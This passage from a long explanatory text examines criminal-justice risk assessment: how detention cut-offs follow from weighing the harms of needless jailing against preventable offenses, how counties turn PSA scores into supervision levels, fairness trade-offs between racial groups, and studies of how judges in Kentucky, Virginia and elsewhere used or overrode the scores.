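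They tested a conventional model with 12 inputs, none of which was race. All 12 differed between Black and white defendants with the same misconduct potential, and nearly all the differences raised Black defendants' scores. The average score was 34.1 percent for Black defendants and 31.1 percent for white defendants. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, the gap was 2.5 points. At the city's usual detention rate, the model would have released Black defendants about 5 percentage points less often than equally risky white defendants. The gap for judges in the team's earlier study was 4.2 points.

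The adjustment removed the racial gap in scores and left only a small one in release recommendations. The new model's mean squared error, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the actual outcome, was also 12.1 percent lower than the conventional model's. This accuracy gain came from a separate change, though Arnold and colleagues call the combined result a rare "free lunch". The conventional model was trained only on released defendants, while the new one used estimates for all defendants. That change alone reduced the error by 12.5 percent, so removing the racial gap made the model slightly less accurate.

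The results depend on several assumptions:

- Within the same court and period, chance decides which judge a defendant gets.
- Judges affect misconduct only by releasing or detaining people, and not, for example, through the bail amount they set.
- The trend among lenient judges continues up to a release rate of 100 percent. The estimated gain in accuracy depends on this too, because nobody can check predictions for people who were in jail.
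- Recorded misconduct means the same thing for both races, which uneven policing could make untrue.

The second and third assumptions matter less for removing the gap than for improving accuracy. When the researchers adjusted the inputs using only released defendants, a gap of 0.2 points remained. A court without randomly assigned judges could therefore try the method.

The adjusted scores would not be calibrated by race, a drawback that the accuracy figure does not show. The team's earlier study estimated average risk in New York at 34.6 percent for white defendants and 43.6 percent for Black defendants. On a rough calculation from the two studies, the adjusted scores would average about 39 and 40 percent, overstating white defendants' risk by about 4 points and understating Black defendants' risk by about as much. Arnold and colleagues accept that their model will fail some other definition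 of fairness, as any model must when base rates differ.

The method also uses each defendant's race to calculate the score. In the example, a person in group A scores 4.2 points lower than a person in group B with the same record, whether or not that record includes a prior arrest. It is unclear whether a court may lawfully do this. Even if it may, equal average scores do not guarantee equal decisions. If the court in the example detained everyone scoring above 50 percent, the adjustment would not change whom it jailed, including 250 people in group A and 150 in group B who would have stayed out of trouble.

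## Turning a score into a decision

The invented shoplifting defendant scored 5 out of 6 for new arrest. In a table that Tuolumne County (2024) in California uses for pretrial release, that score corresponds to a 45 percent chance of a new arrest. The county took the figure from the places where researchers developed and tested the PSA. Before a judge can use it to decide whether to release him, someone has to decide how much risk is too much. That depends on how bad it would be to release someone who is then arrested again, or to detain someone who wouldn't have been.

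### Deriving a cut-off from costs

Let p be the chance that a defendant would commit an offense if released. Let C_FP be the cost of detaining someone needlessly, and C_FN the cost of releasing someone whose offense detention would have prevented. If the court detains the defendant, the expected cost is (1 − p)C_FP. If it releases him, the expected cost is pC_FN. Detention is the less costly choice when

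pC_FN > (1 − p)C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

In Tuolumne's table, the chance of a new arrest is 9, 15, 22, 32, 45 and 53 percent for scores 1 to 6. Applying three different cost ratios to these percentages would lead to very different policies.

| Cost of needless detention to cost of preventable offense | Cut-off | New-arrest scores that lead to detention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 0.20 | 3, 4, 5 and 6 |
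| 1 to 1 | 0.50 | 6 |
| 3 to 1 | 0.75 | None |

The 21-year-old would go to jail under the first ratio and go home under the other two.

Any cut-off implies a judgment about how bad a preventable offense is compared with a needless detention, even if the people who chose it didn't think in those terms. A court that detains everyone above a 10 percent risk is treating a preventable offense as nine times as bad as a needless detention. Dane County's judges did better than the PSA alone when a needless detention was counted as more than 1.78 times as bad as a preventable offense, a ratio that would put the cut-off at 64 percent.

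C_FN should be the harm of the offense minus the harm of jailing the person who would have committed it. If jail does 1 unit of harm to anyone and the offense does 5, C_FN is 4, the ratio of C_FP to C_FN is 1 to 4, and the cut-off is 0.20. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, get the same answer more directly by dividing the harm of detention by the harm of the offense. If jail is at least as harmful as the offense, no level of risk justifies detention. A court should therefore use a much higher cut-off for shoplifting than for robbery, but it can't tell which one to use from a score that predicts "any arrest".

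In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) tried to measure the two harms by surveying people on how they weigh time in jail against being the victim of a crime. They conclude that even a short time in jail is so harmful that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing instrument can identify people with that much risk. Answers to hypothetical questions are an unreliable basis for exact numbers, but most cut-offs are set without measuring harm.

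### What "high risk" can hide

People labeled "high risk" often have less than a 50 percent chance of the predicted event, although the label suggests that it will probably happen. In Harris County, about 10 percent of people with the PSA's violence flag were arrested for a new violent offense. Detaining people because of the flag alone would make sense only if a preventable violent offense were at least about nine times as bad as a needless detention.

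The Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* puts people who score 6 for failure to appear and 4 for new arrest in its "High" level. According to the table, 65 percent of people with that failure-to-appear score come to court, and 68 percent of people with that new-arrest score are not arrested again.

The risk is much lower for the crimes that people fear most. According to New Jersey Courts, less than 1 percent of released defendants have been rearrested for very serious crimes each year since 2018. Even in a group with five times that risk, at least 95 people in 100 would not be rearrested for such a crime.

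Wording can also make the same risk sound better or worse. In *Promoting Success*, Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR) says scores should be shown as a likelihood of success. Tuolumne's table therefore gives the 21-year-old a 55 percent chance of staying arrest-free. A judge may react differently to a 45 percent chance of arrest.

### How a county writes its table

Counties that use the PSA usually build their cut-offs into a decision-making framework. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* explains how to write one. A team of judges, prosecutors, defense lawyers, police, jail and pretrial staff, and people who work with victims starts with a blank grid with a box for each pair of scores. For each box, the team chooses how closely to supervise a typical person with those scores. It then decides what each level of supervision involves, and whether certain charges should raise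 the level regardless of the scores. Without such a rule, someone with no record who is accused of a very violent crime could get the lightest conditions.

A county new to the PSA doesn't know how often its defendants with each score will come to court or be arrested. APPR suggests starting with figures from the places that developed and tested the PSA, then revising the table as local results come in. This is Tuolumne's grid. The numbers are supervision levels, and a dash marks a box the county left blank.

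| Failure-to-appear score | New arrest 1 | New arrest 2 | New arrest 3 | New arrest 4 | New arrest 5 | New arrest 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (89% appear) | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 (85%) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | – |
| 3 (81%) | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 (73%) | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 (69%) | – | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 (65%) | – | – | – | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Everyone gets court date reminders. Level 2 adds a monthly check for new charges, level 3 adds automated check-ins, and level 4 requires in-person check-ins and allows electronic monitoring. If the charge is serious or violent, staff can move someone at any of the first three levels up one level.

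The 21-year-old scored 4 for failure to appear and 5 for new arrest, which puts him at level 3. If he had missed two recent hearings instead of one, he would have scored 5 on both scales. The next table shows the recommendations he would get in Tuolumne and Calaveras, and under both New Jersey Courts' *Pretrial Release Recommendation Decision Making Framework (DMF)* (2024) and the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*.

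| Place | Scores of 4 and 5 | Scores of 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Calaveras County | Release with phone check-ins | Release with phone check-ins |
| Tuolumne County | Release with automated check-ins and monthly record checks | The same |
| New Jersey | Release with a call and a meeting every other week | The same, plus electronic monitoring or home detention if the charge is serious enough to allow detention |
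| New Orleans | Release with two calls and two meetings a month | A detention hearing |

The tables for the neighboring counties of Calaveras and Tuolumne show identical success rates for each score, so the counties agree about the defendant's risk and differ only about what to do with him. With the second pair of scores, he could be released in Calaveras with an occasional phone call, but in New Orleans he would face a hearing on whether to jail him.

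Judges and other local officials in New Orleans wrote the city's framework, according to Orleans Parish Criminal District Court's *Public Safety Assessment Bench Card* (2024). APPR says a framework should never include detention, because the law determines who is eligible for it and judges should use the table only after deciding on release. New Jersey's framework also departs from this advice by generally recommending "no release" for anyone with a 6 on either scale, unless the charge is too minor to allow detention.

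A county's resources also affect its table. Utah Courts' *Decision-Making Frameworks (DMFs) by County* explains that each county's framework depends on the supervision available there. A defendant might therefore get lighter conditions in a county that has no staff to supervise him. Los Angeles and Alameda counties use the PSA without any table, according to California Courts (2024).

Politicians can change a tool's recommendations without changing how it calculates scores. In a letter, the New Jersey Attorney General complained about a defendant who faced three weapons charges but had the lowest possible scores. Pretrial staff recommended release, and the judge followed the recommendation. Prosecutors had not asked for detention, and the Attorney General wrote that low scores made it harder to get. In 2022, a state law began requiring a "no release" recommendation for certain gun charges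 (New Jersey Courts, 2022), whatever the defendant's score.

### One cut-off for everyone or one for each group

A court could also narrow a racial gap in false positives by using a different cut-off for each group. Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 defendants, and the court has room to detain 400 people in total. In group A, 200 have a 60 percent risk of offending, 100 have a 50 percent risk and 700 have a 10 percent risk. In group B, 100 have an 80 percent risk, 100 have a 40 percent risk and 800 have a 15 percent risk.

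| | Cut-off of 45% for everyone | Cut-offs of 55% for A and 35% for B |
|---|---|---|
| Detained in group A | 300 | 200 |
| Detained in group B | 100 | 200 |
| False positive rate, group A | 17% | 11% |
| False positive rate, group B | 3% | 11% |
| Offenses prevented | 250 | 240 |

The separate cut-offs equalize the false positive rates, but they require the court to release 100 people from group A who each have a 50 percent risk of offending and detain 100 people from group B who each have a 40 percent risk. On average, this leads to ten more offenses than if the court did the reverse.

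The gap under the single cut-off arises because group A has more people just above the line, even though both groups have the same average risk, with a base rate of 24 percent. Corbett-Davies and colleagues show the same thing with simulated groups. They also prove that if the risk estimates are right, a single cut-off prevents the most crime for a given number of detentions. Among rules that equalize false positive rates, the best one uses a separate cut-off for each group.

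They then estimated the trade-off with ProPublica's data from Broward County. They built a model that predicted arrest for a violent crime within two years without using race, and applied it to 3,377 Black and white defendants. Every rule they tested detained 30 percent of defendants, the share that COMPAS rated medium or high risk. With a single cut-off, the court would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among people with no later violent arrest, it would detain 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants. The table compares three fairness rules with that single cut-off.

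| Rule | Share of detainees whom the single cut-off would release | Increase in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

An increase of 7 percent means 107 arrests for violent crime for every 100 under the single cut-off. Deciding whether equal false positive rates justify that increase is another judgment about how to weigh harms.

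Cofone and Khern-am-nuai object that such estimates treat arrests as crimes. The objection is weaker here because this model left out arrests for drugs and other nonviolent offenses. But police solve assaults at different rates in different places, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 7 percent.

Separate cut-offs for different groups can send one person to jail while a riskier person from another group goes home. Supporters of a single cut-off can say that it holds everyone to the same standard, but it guarantees equal treatment only if the risk estimates are equally careful for everyone. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. Twenty percent of each race will reoffend, and defendants with a risk above 30 percent are jailed. The official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10, 20 and 40 percent, but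 ignores white defendants' records and rates them all at 20 percent. The scores are calibrated and the cut-off is the same for both races, yet the only defendants jailed are the Black defendants rated at 40 percent.

The calculation also assumes that jail does the same harm to everyone. If it does more harm to single parents, the same calculation gives them a higher cut-off, whatever their race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that they count only immediate effects, which leaves out any lasting damage detention does to a neighborhood.

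### The New York City simulation

*Beyond the Algorithm* (Picard, Watkins and colleagues, 2019), from the nonprofit Center for Court Innovation, rejects race-specific cut-offs as impractical and probably unconstitutional. The researchers instead tested whether a court could narrow the racial gap by considering the charge as well as the score.

The study used records of more than 175,000 Black, Hispanic and white people arrested in New York City in 2015. Its score added up points for nine factors, including age, sex and criminal record but not race, and sorted people into five risk categories. The score's AUC was between 0.72 and 0.74 for each racial group. In the top category, 70 to 72 percent of each group were rearrested within two years. Across all categories, 43 percent of Black defendants, 34 percent of Hispanic defendants and 26 percent of white defendants were rearrested in that time.

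The two-year follow-up overstates the top category's risk before trial. Of the people who were rearrested, only 36 percent were rearrested before their original case ended. If the same share applied to the top category, its pretrial risk would be about 26 percent, above a cut-off of 20 percent but far below one of 50 percent.

Picard and colleagues compared the judges' actual decisions with three rules, assuming judges would follow each rule in every case. They defined a serious charge as a violent felony or domestic violence. These are the percentages of each group in jail.

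| Rule | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| Detain the top two risk categories | 37% | 29% | 18% |
| Detain the top category only | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Detain people in the top two categories who also have a serious charge | 13% | 14% | 13% |

Detaining only defendants in the highest risk category would jail fewer people of every race than the judges did, but the gap in detention rates between Black and white defendants would grow from 9 percentage points to 12. Considering the charge as well as the score would nearly eliminate the gap and cut detention by about half. Picard and colleagues therefore recommend reserving detention for people with both a serious charge and a high score.

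But the published figures for that last rule can't all be right. It detains only people in the top two categories, so it can't detain more people needlessly than a rule that detains everyone in those categories. Yet the report lists a false positive rate for white defendants of 14 percent under the narrower rule and 10 percent under the broader one.

One possible explanation is that the analysis counted people with a serious charge who were *outside* the top two categories. Detaining everyone with a serious charge would jail 21 percent of Black defendants and 15 percent of white defendants, according to an endnote. About 63 percent of all Black defendants and 82 percent of all white defendants were outside the top two categories. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 13 and 12 percent, close to the published 13 and 13. The same calculation for false positives gives 16 and 14 percent,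 exactly as published.

If this explanation is correct, subtraction suggests that the recommended rule would jail about 8 percent of Black defendants, 5 percent of Hispanic defendants and 2 percent of white defendants. That is even fewer people than the researchers reported, but the gap between Black and white defendants would still be about 6 points. Only the case records could confirm this.

Even with that doubt, the simulation shows that the same score can widen or narrow the racial gap in detention, depending on the rule the court applies. The gap between Black and white defendants was 9 points under the judges. It would be 19 points if the court detained the top two risk categories, 12 if it detained only the top one, and between 0 and 6 if it also required a serious charge. Part of the narrowing comes from jailing fewer people, and the gap could still grow as a ratio. If the court jailed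 8 percent of Black defendants and 2 percent of white defendants, it would jail Black defendants four times as often, compared with 1.4 times under the judges.

Picard and colleagues did not estimate how many additional arrests each rule would lead to. Requiring a serious charge before detention would release people who are likely to be arrested again but whose current charge is minor. The cost formula can justify releasing them if their likely new offenses are also minor. But the score predicts new arrests of any kind, so it can't identify which people charged with shoplifting will later commit a robbery.

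## What happens when judges see the score

Even a fair score can lead to unfair decisions, because a judge decides how to use it. The judge may ignore it, or follow it for some defendants and not for others. Seeing the score may also change how much weight the judge gives to risk compared with other concerns, such as a defendant's youth. Kentucky and Virginia have given judges scores for many years, and economists have studied how the judges used them.

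### Kentucky's 2011 law

Kentucky has scored defendants since 1976, according to McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis article. By spring 2011, court staff were using a checklist of 12 questions worth up to 24 points. Within a day of booking, a pretrial officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could also mention whether the defendant's risk was low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more). The judge then set bail in a few minutes.

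In June 2011, a new state law made the risk level a required part of that call. It also recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, but made no recommendation for people at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving the officer a reason as short as "flight risk".

To follow the law's recommendations, judges would have had to grant release without money bail far more often. About 90 percent of defendants were at low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting such release in only about 32 percent of cases. The American Constitution Society brief estimates that the pretrial release rate would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. It rose by 4 points, from 63 to 67 percent.

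Overrides explain much but not all of the shortfall. Some defendants can pay their bail and would have gone home anyway, so dropping it doesn't add to the number released. Dropping bail matters a great deal for those who can't pay. McKay describes a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail before trial in 2018 because he could not pay $7,500.

Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, studied the law in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that even the small increase in release faded as judges went back to their old habits, and that missed court dates and pretrial crime rose somewhat. Judges in areas with more white defendants became more lenient than judges elsewhere. Once Stevenson accounted for these regional differences, the law had no remaining effect on racial disparities.

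### A recommendation with no new information

Most courts introduce a score and a recommendation together, so researchers can't tell which one changed the judges' decisions. In Kentucky, judges could already hear the risk level before the law added a recommendation. Albright (2024) used this to separate the two in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*. If a recommendation influences judges only by giving them information about risk, adding one should not have changed their decisions, because the checklist and the risk levels stayed the same.

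Judges' use of lenient bail, Albright's term for release without money bail, rose by about 15 percentage points from 31 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

Albright also looked at defendants close to the cut-off. Judges heard only the words "moderate" or "high", so defendants with scores of 13 and 14 sounded quite different. Before the law took effect, a score just on the moderate side raised the chance of lenient bail by 6.5 percentage points. Afterwards, it raised the chance by 12.7 points. The labels were the same in both periods, so the additional 6.2 points should come from the recommendation.

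Some judges may not have asked about the risk level until the law required it, in which case they would have been responding to the label as well as the recommendation. To check, Albright used the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The label's effect there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after, which suggests judges had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases.

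The 2024 draft estimated that the advice increased lenient bail in borderline cases by about half. A later draft, Albright (2025), lowers the estimate to between 30 and 40 percent, or 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points over the 16 percent rate for people just above the cut-off. Even the lower estimate is large for advice that contained no new facts about the defendant.

Lenient bail rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent, even among people charged with a misdemeanor who scored zero on the checklist. These are the clearest cases, since a judge hardly needs a label to see that such a person is low risk.

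### Cover for the judge

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects judges from blame. Kentucky's judges are elected. Everybody can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can find out whether it was necessary to set bail for someone who then stayed in jail. A judge who worries about reputation therefore has a reason to be too harsh.

The model is a version of the cut-off formula, with costs to the judge in place of costs to society. Let p be the chance of misconduct under lenient bail, and q the chance that the defendant stays in jail if the judge sets money bail. Let M be the blame the judge expects for misconduct after lenient bail, and D the cost to the judge of jailing someone. The judge sets money bail when

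pM > qD

Suppose q is 0.5, D is 1 and M is 5. The judge will set money bail for anyone whose risk is above 10 percent. Now suppose the legislature recommends leniency. If the defendant commits a crime, the judge can point to the law, so M falls to 2.5 and the cut-off rises to 20 percent. A defendant with a 15 percent risk now avoids money bail, though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

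Judges sometimes say this openly. Albright cites a report that New York City judges, after the state's bail reforms, told courtrooms they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. An assessment that points toward detention can have the opposite effect, making it more dangerous for an official to be lenient. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) similarly suggests that using these tools may lend legitimacy to officials who make highly consequential decisions.

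The Kentucky data fit this account but don't prove it. Judges may have felt they should respect the legislature's wishes, or may not have wanted to give a reason for an override in a call that lasted a few minutes. Either motive would produce the same increase in lenient bail. Under all three explanations, the judges were responding to something other than better information about risk.

### Who got the benefit

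Defendants with the same score got the same recommendation, but it helped white defendants more. In the 2024 draft, Albright estimates that it raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with the same score had received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants received it more often at every score that qualified for the recommendation.

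Black defendants scored somewhat higher on average than white defendants, 6.4 compared with 5.3. If the recommendation alone had decided bail, this difference would have made them 3.3 percentage points less likely to get lenient bail. In practice they were 9.3 percentage points less likely. Most of the gap therefore came from how judges used the recommendation.

The racial disparity could have arisen without any individual judge treating Black and white defendants differently. For example, a hypothetical state might have two counties, each with a judge who ignores race.

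| | White defendants | Black defendants | Lenient bail before | Lenient bail after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rural county | 900 | 100 | 30% | 50% |
| City | 400 | 600 | 30% | 35% |

Before the recommendation, 30 percent of each racial group gets lenient bail. Afterwards, 45 percent of white defendants and 37 percent of Black defendants get it, because most Black defendants live in places where the judge barely responds to the recommendation.

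Something like this happened in Kentucky. When Albright's analysis let the recommendation's effect vary by judge, the racial difference in that effect shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. A judge's response was about 4 points smaller for every additional 10 percentage points of Black defendants in their caseload.

Albright suggests that judges in more racially mixed places may expect a recommendation to protect them less. That is possible, but such places also differ in other ways. The relationship is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural, so city judges may have responded less for reasons unrelated to race.

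### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines for two groups, leaving the final decision to judges. For people convicted of nonviolent felonies, the guidelines recommended diversion from jail or prison if the score was low. For people convicted of sex offenses, they allowed a longer sentence if the score was high.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that risk scores influenced judges' sentencing decisions. Nonviolent offenders whose scores just qualified them for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion.

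The state did not get the benefits it hoped for. Sentences became shorter for people with low scores and longer for people with high scores, and these changes offset each other, leaving total incarceration for nonviolent offenses the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of the drop in reoffending that should have come from locking up riskier people in place of safer ones. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

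Age was a large part of the reason. Young people tend to get high scores, but many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy, because they think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who commits the same crime. The table shows how the scores changed the treatment of young defendants compared with older ones, and what a simulation suggests would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

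| Change for young defendants relative to older ones | Actual | With full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of incarceration | 4 points higher | 15 points higher |
| Sentence length | 12% longer | 53% longer |

Stevenson and Doleac think earlier studies, including studies of bail, overestimated judges' errors by counting this kind of leniency as a mistake. In the published version of their paper (2024), they conclude that strict compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young people. Whether that would have been fairer depends on how much youth should count at sentencing, which a prediction of reoffending can't settle.

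The researchers also tested other explanations for the lack of effect on reoffending. One was that prison makes people more likely to offend after release, offsetting the crimes it prevents while they are incarcerated. But when the researchers compared people just above and just below the cut-offs, they found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years after sentencing. Another explanation was that the score predicted reoffending poorly. Even the best instrument they could build explained less than 3 percent of the variation in who reoffended, though it could still separate higher-risk groups from lower-risk ones.

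Virginia had designed its risk score for sex offenses so that it could only justify longer sentences, yet the average sentence for these offenses fell. Sentences for high-risk people did become longer, but those for low-risk people became shorter by more. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection. Judges told them in interviews that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than imprisoning someone who wouldn't have. Their explanation is similar to Albright's account of bail in Kentucky.

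### Race and overrides in Virginia

Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that the scores changed racial disparities in sentencing statewide, although they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. The disparity grew in the courts that responded most to the scores, partly because Black defendants had higher scores on average. Judges were also more likely to be lenient toward a white defendant with a high score than toward a Black defendant with the same score.

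These racial differences are harder to defend than leniency toward the young, because youth is a traditional reason for a lighter sentence. Facts missing from the score might explain part of the difference, but a judge who makes exceptions mainly for white defendants can give unequal sentences to people with the same score.

Yi-Jen Ho led a second study of Virginia, which covered more than 50,000 convictions for drug offenses, fraud and larceny. Tulane University calls the tool artificial intelligence in its announcement, *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, but the tool seems to be the state's score for nonviolent offenses. A recommendation for an alternative punishment made low-risk people 16 percent more likely to avoid incarceration for drug crimes, 11 percent more likely for fraud and 6 percent more likely for larceny. It also shortened jail terms by nearly a month on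 average. This is consistent with Stevenson and Doleac's finding of no overall reduction, because they also counted the high-risk people whose sentences got longer.

Judges had long treated women more leniently than men, and Ho found that the recommendations narrowed this gap. But judges rejected recommendations for alternatives disproportionately often when the defendant was Black. Black defendants were 6 percent less likely to get probation than similar white defendants and served about a month longer.

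Ho also concludes that following the tool's recommendations reduces reoffending. When the tool recommended an alternative punishment, about 14 percent of people reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with almost 26 percent if the judge chose incarceration. These figures are weak support for the claim, because the judges may have imprisoned the people who worried them most, and those people may have been riskier in ways the score missed. Stevenson and Doleac's comparison of people on either side of a cut-off is less prone to this problem, and it suggests that incarceration lowered reoffending.

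### Measuring what an override is worth

Judges in Kentucky and Virginia often override scores, but the evidence from those states doesn't show whether their overrides improve predictions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this in a large mid-Atlantic city that was one of the first places to use a pretrial score. Bail judges there are allowed to consider only the risk of pretrial misconduct.

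The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate, to separate skill from strictness. A judge who agrees with the algorithm's ranking but wants to release more people will move the cut-off and do exactly as well as the algorithm would at that release rate. A judge who does better or worse must be releasing different people than the algorithm would.

Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 700 people, of whom 126 (18 percent) commit misconduct. The algorithm would instead release the 700 people with the lowest scores, but the judge overrode some of those scores and jailed the defendants. To estimate how they would have behaved if released, the researchers extend the trend across judges to the point where everyone in this low-scoring group is free, as Arnold and colleagues did for whole caseloads in New York. If the estimated misconduct rate for the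 group is 15 percent, 105 of the 700 would have committed misconduct, so the judge's overrides added 21 cases.

On average, overrides in the city raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Nearly 70 percent could have had less misconduct by choosing at random which recommendations to reject. But the remaining 10 percent did better than the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer.

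The findings were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. They also held within groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of charge. So mercy toward young defendants doesn't seem to explain the judges' poor results, though it may in Virginia. The estimates still depend on correctly extending the trend to people the judges had jailed.

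The Dane County trial's analysis, by contrast, never found the PSA alone to be better than the judges, but it compared the judges with a stricter set of recommendations. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which is a better test of whether judges or an algorithm can more accurately tell risky defendants from safe ones.

### What the best judges do differently

The successful judges resembled the others in age and other demographics, politics and years on the bench. They overrode the algorithm about as often, and for defendants who had very similar recorded characteristics. But they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

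The difference seems to be in how the judges used information the algorithm lacked. To test this, Angelova and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' own release decisions from the recorded facts alone. It copied a judge's usual habits but left out whatever the judge learned elsewhere. The best judges did better than the model, so the additional information was helping them. The others did worse, so whatever they added was mostly noise.

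The less successful judges set money bail more often and gave too much weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offense while on pretrial release, they overreacted by detaining more low-risk defendants afterward. This had no detectable benefit, since one defendant's crime reveals almost nothing about the next.

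Angelova and colleagues also asked the judges which facts mattered to them when setting money bail. The best judges put much more weight than the others on mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford to pay, and much less on demographic factors, including race. They were also more likely to order treatment or counseling instead of bail. These survey answers fit the court records, but they can't show that any one of these habits caused the better results.

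A court could use these findings to teach judges to ask about money and mental health, or to limit overrides by judges with poor records. Banning all overrides would reduce misconduct on average, but it would also prevent good overrides. To keep only the good ones, a court would first have to measure each judge's results, which few courts do.

### When a score changes what people care about

A score can also affect a decision by drawing attention to risk. Bail involves other concerns, including a defendant's liberty, job and family. If a judge sees a high risk score and no comparable score for the harm of jail, risk may dominate the decision even if the score is accurate.

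Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, tested how risk scores affect decisions by 2,140 members of the public. Some decided whether to release defendants before trial, and others decided on government loans. The researchers measured both how risky people thought each case was and what they decided, to see whether a score changed the link between the two.

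In the experiment's bail cases, participants who saw a risk score reacted more strongly to increases in risk. This can widen a racial gap in detention even when predictions improve. Suppose people think the average risk is 45 percent in one group and 35 percent in another. If each point of risk raises the detention rate by 1 point, the gap in detention is 10 points. If seeing a score raises that effect to 1.2 points, the gap becomes 12, even though people's estimates of risk haven't changed. The shift in the experiment was smaller, increasing the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 percent. In the loan cases, seeing a score made people more cautious and reduced lending by 8.3 percent.

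Green and Chen's earlier experiment, *Disparate Interactions*, measured predictions instead of decisions. Participants who saw the algorithm's advice still predicted less accurately than the algorithm did. In response to the advice, they also raised their risk estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

Neither experiment involved judges, who have training and settled habits. Judges in Virginia resisted high scores for young people. Still, Kentucky's judges also changed their decisions without learning anything new about risk. The recommendation made them more lenient, while the score in Green and Chen's bail cases made participants more sensitive to risk. The information a court shows judges, and how it is worded, can change policy in either direction without anyone voting for the change.

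### How large the effects are

Giving judges risk scores has had much smaller effects in practice than in simulations. The effects in Kentucky and Virginia fell far short of those estimated for the New York model, and the Dane County trial found no measurable effect on outcomes.

A 2019 meta-analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues, *Impact of Risk Assessment Instruments on Rates of Pretrial Detention, Postconviction Placements, and Release*, gives a slightly more hopeful average. It combined 22 studies of about 1.4 million adults and adolescents. After courts and agencies adopted risk tools, the odds of detention or another restrictive placement were 37 percent lower, and the odds of reoffending were 15 percent lower. With those reductions, a restrictive placement rate of 40 percent would fall to about 30 percent, and a reoffending rate of 40 percent would fall to about 36 percent.

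Most of this evidence is weak. Places often adopt a score as part of a wider reform, as Kentucky did, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the score's effect from the effects of the other changes. When Viljoen and colleagues removed the studies with a high risk of bias, neither reduction was statistically significant, and they rated the strength of the evidence as low. They also found too little research to say whether adopting these tools reduces or worsens racial disparities.

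## Whether a model can be fairer than the people who made it

People decide what a risk score predicts, which facts it counts and how high a score has to be before it leads to jail. Critics often conclude that the score can't be fairer than those people. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. People choose every part of a model.
2. Those people are biased.
3. A model can be no fairer than the people who chose its parts.
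4. So the model is at most as fair as they are.

The first two premises are hard to deny, although a computer sets the weights once people have chosen the data and the method. The third is much weaker. A prejudiced clerk who assigns cases to judges by lottery will still assign them without regard to race, because the clerk's prejudice cannot affect the draw.

The conclusion also runs together several claims that could be true or false separately:

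- A model is no fairer than the past decisions in its data.
- A model is no fairer than its designers would be if they decided the cases themselves.
- A model can't be fair by a standard that its designers do not hold.

The argument that algorithmic bias is inescapable may lead people to reject a fairer process. Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly assigned business decision-makers to read different arguments about AI fairness. Managers who read this one tended to choose manual review over AI, even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities. Arguments that compared AI with the existing process had the opposite effect.

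### A copy that beats the judges

The claim about past decisions is easiest to test with a model trained only on those decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues built one alongside their New York City model of missed court dates. They trained it to predict whether a judge would jail a defendant, using the recorded facts about each defendant but no data on who missed court.

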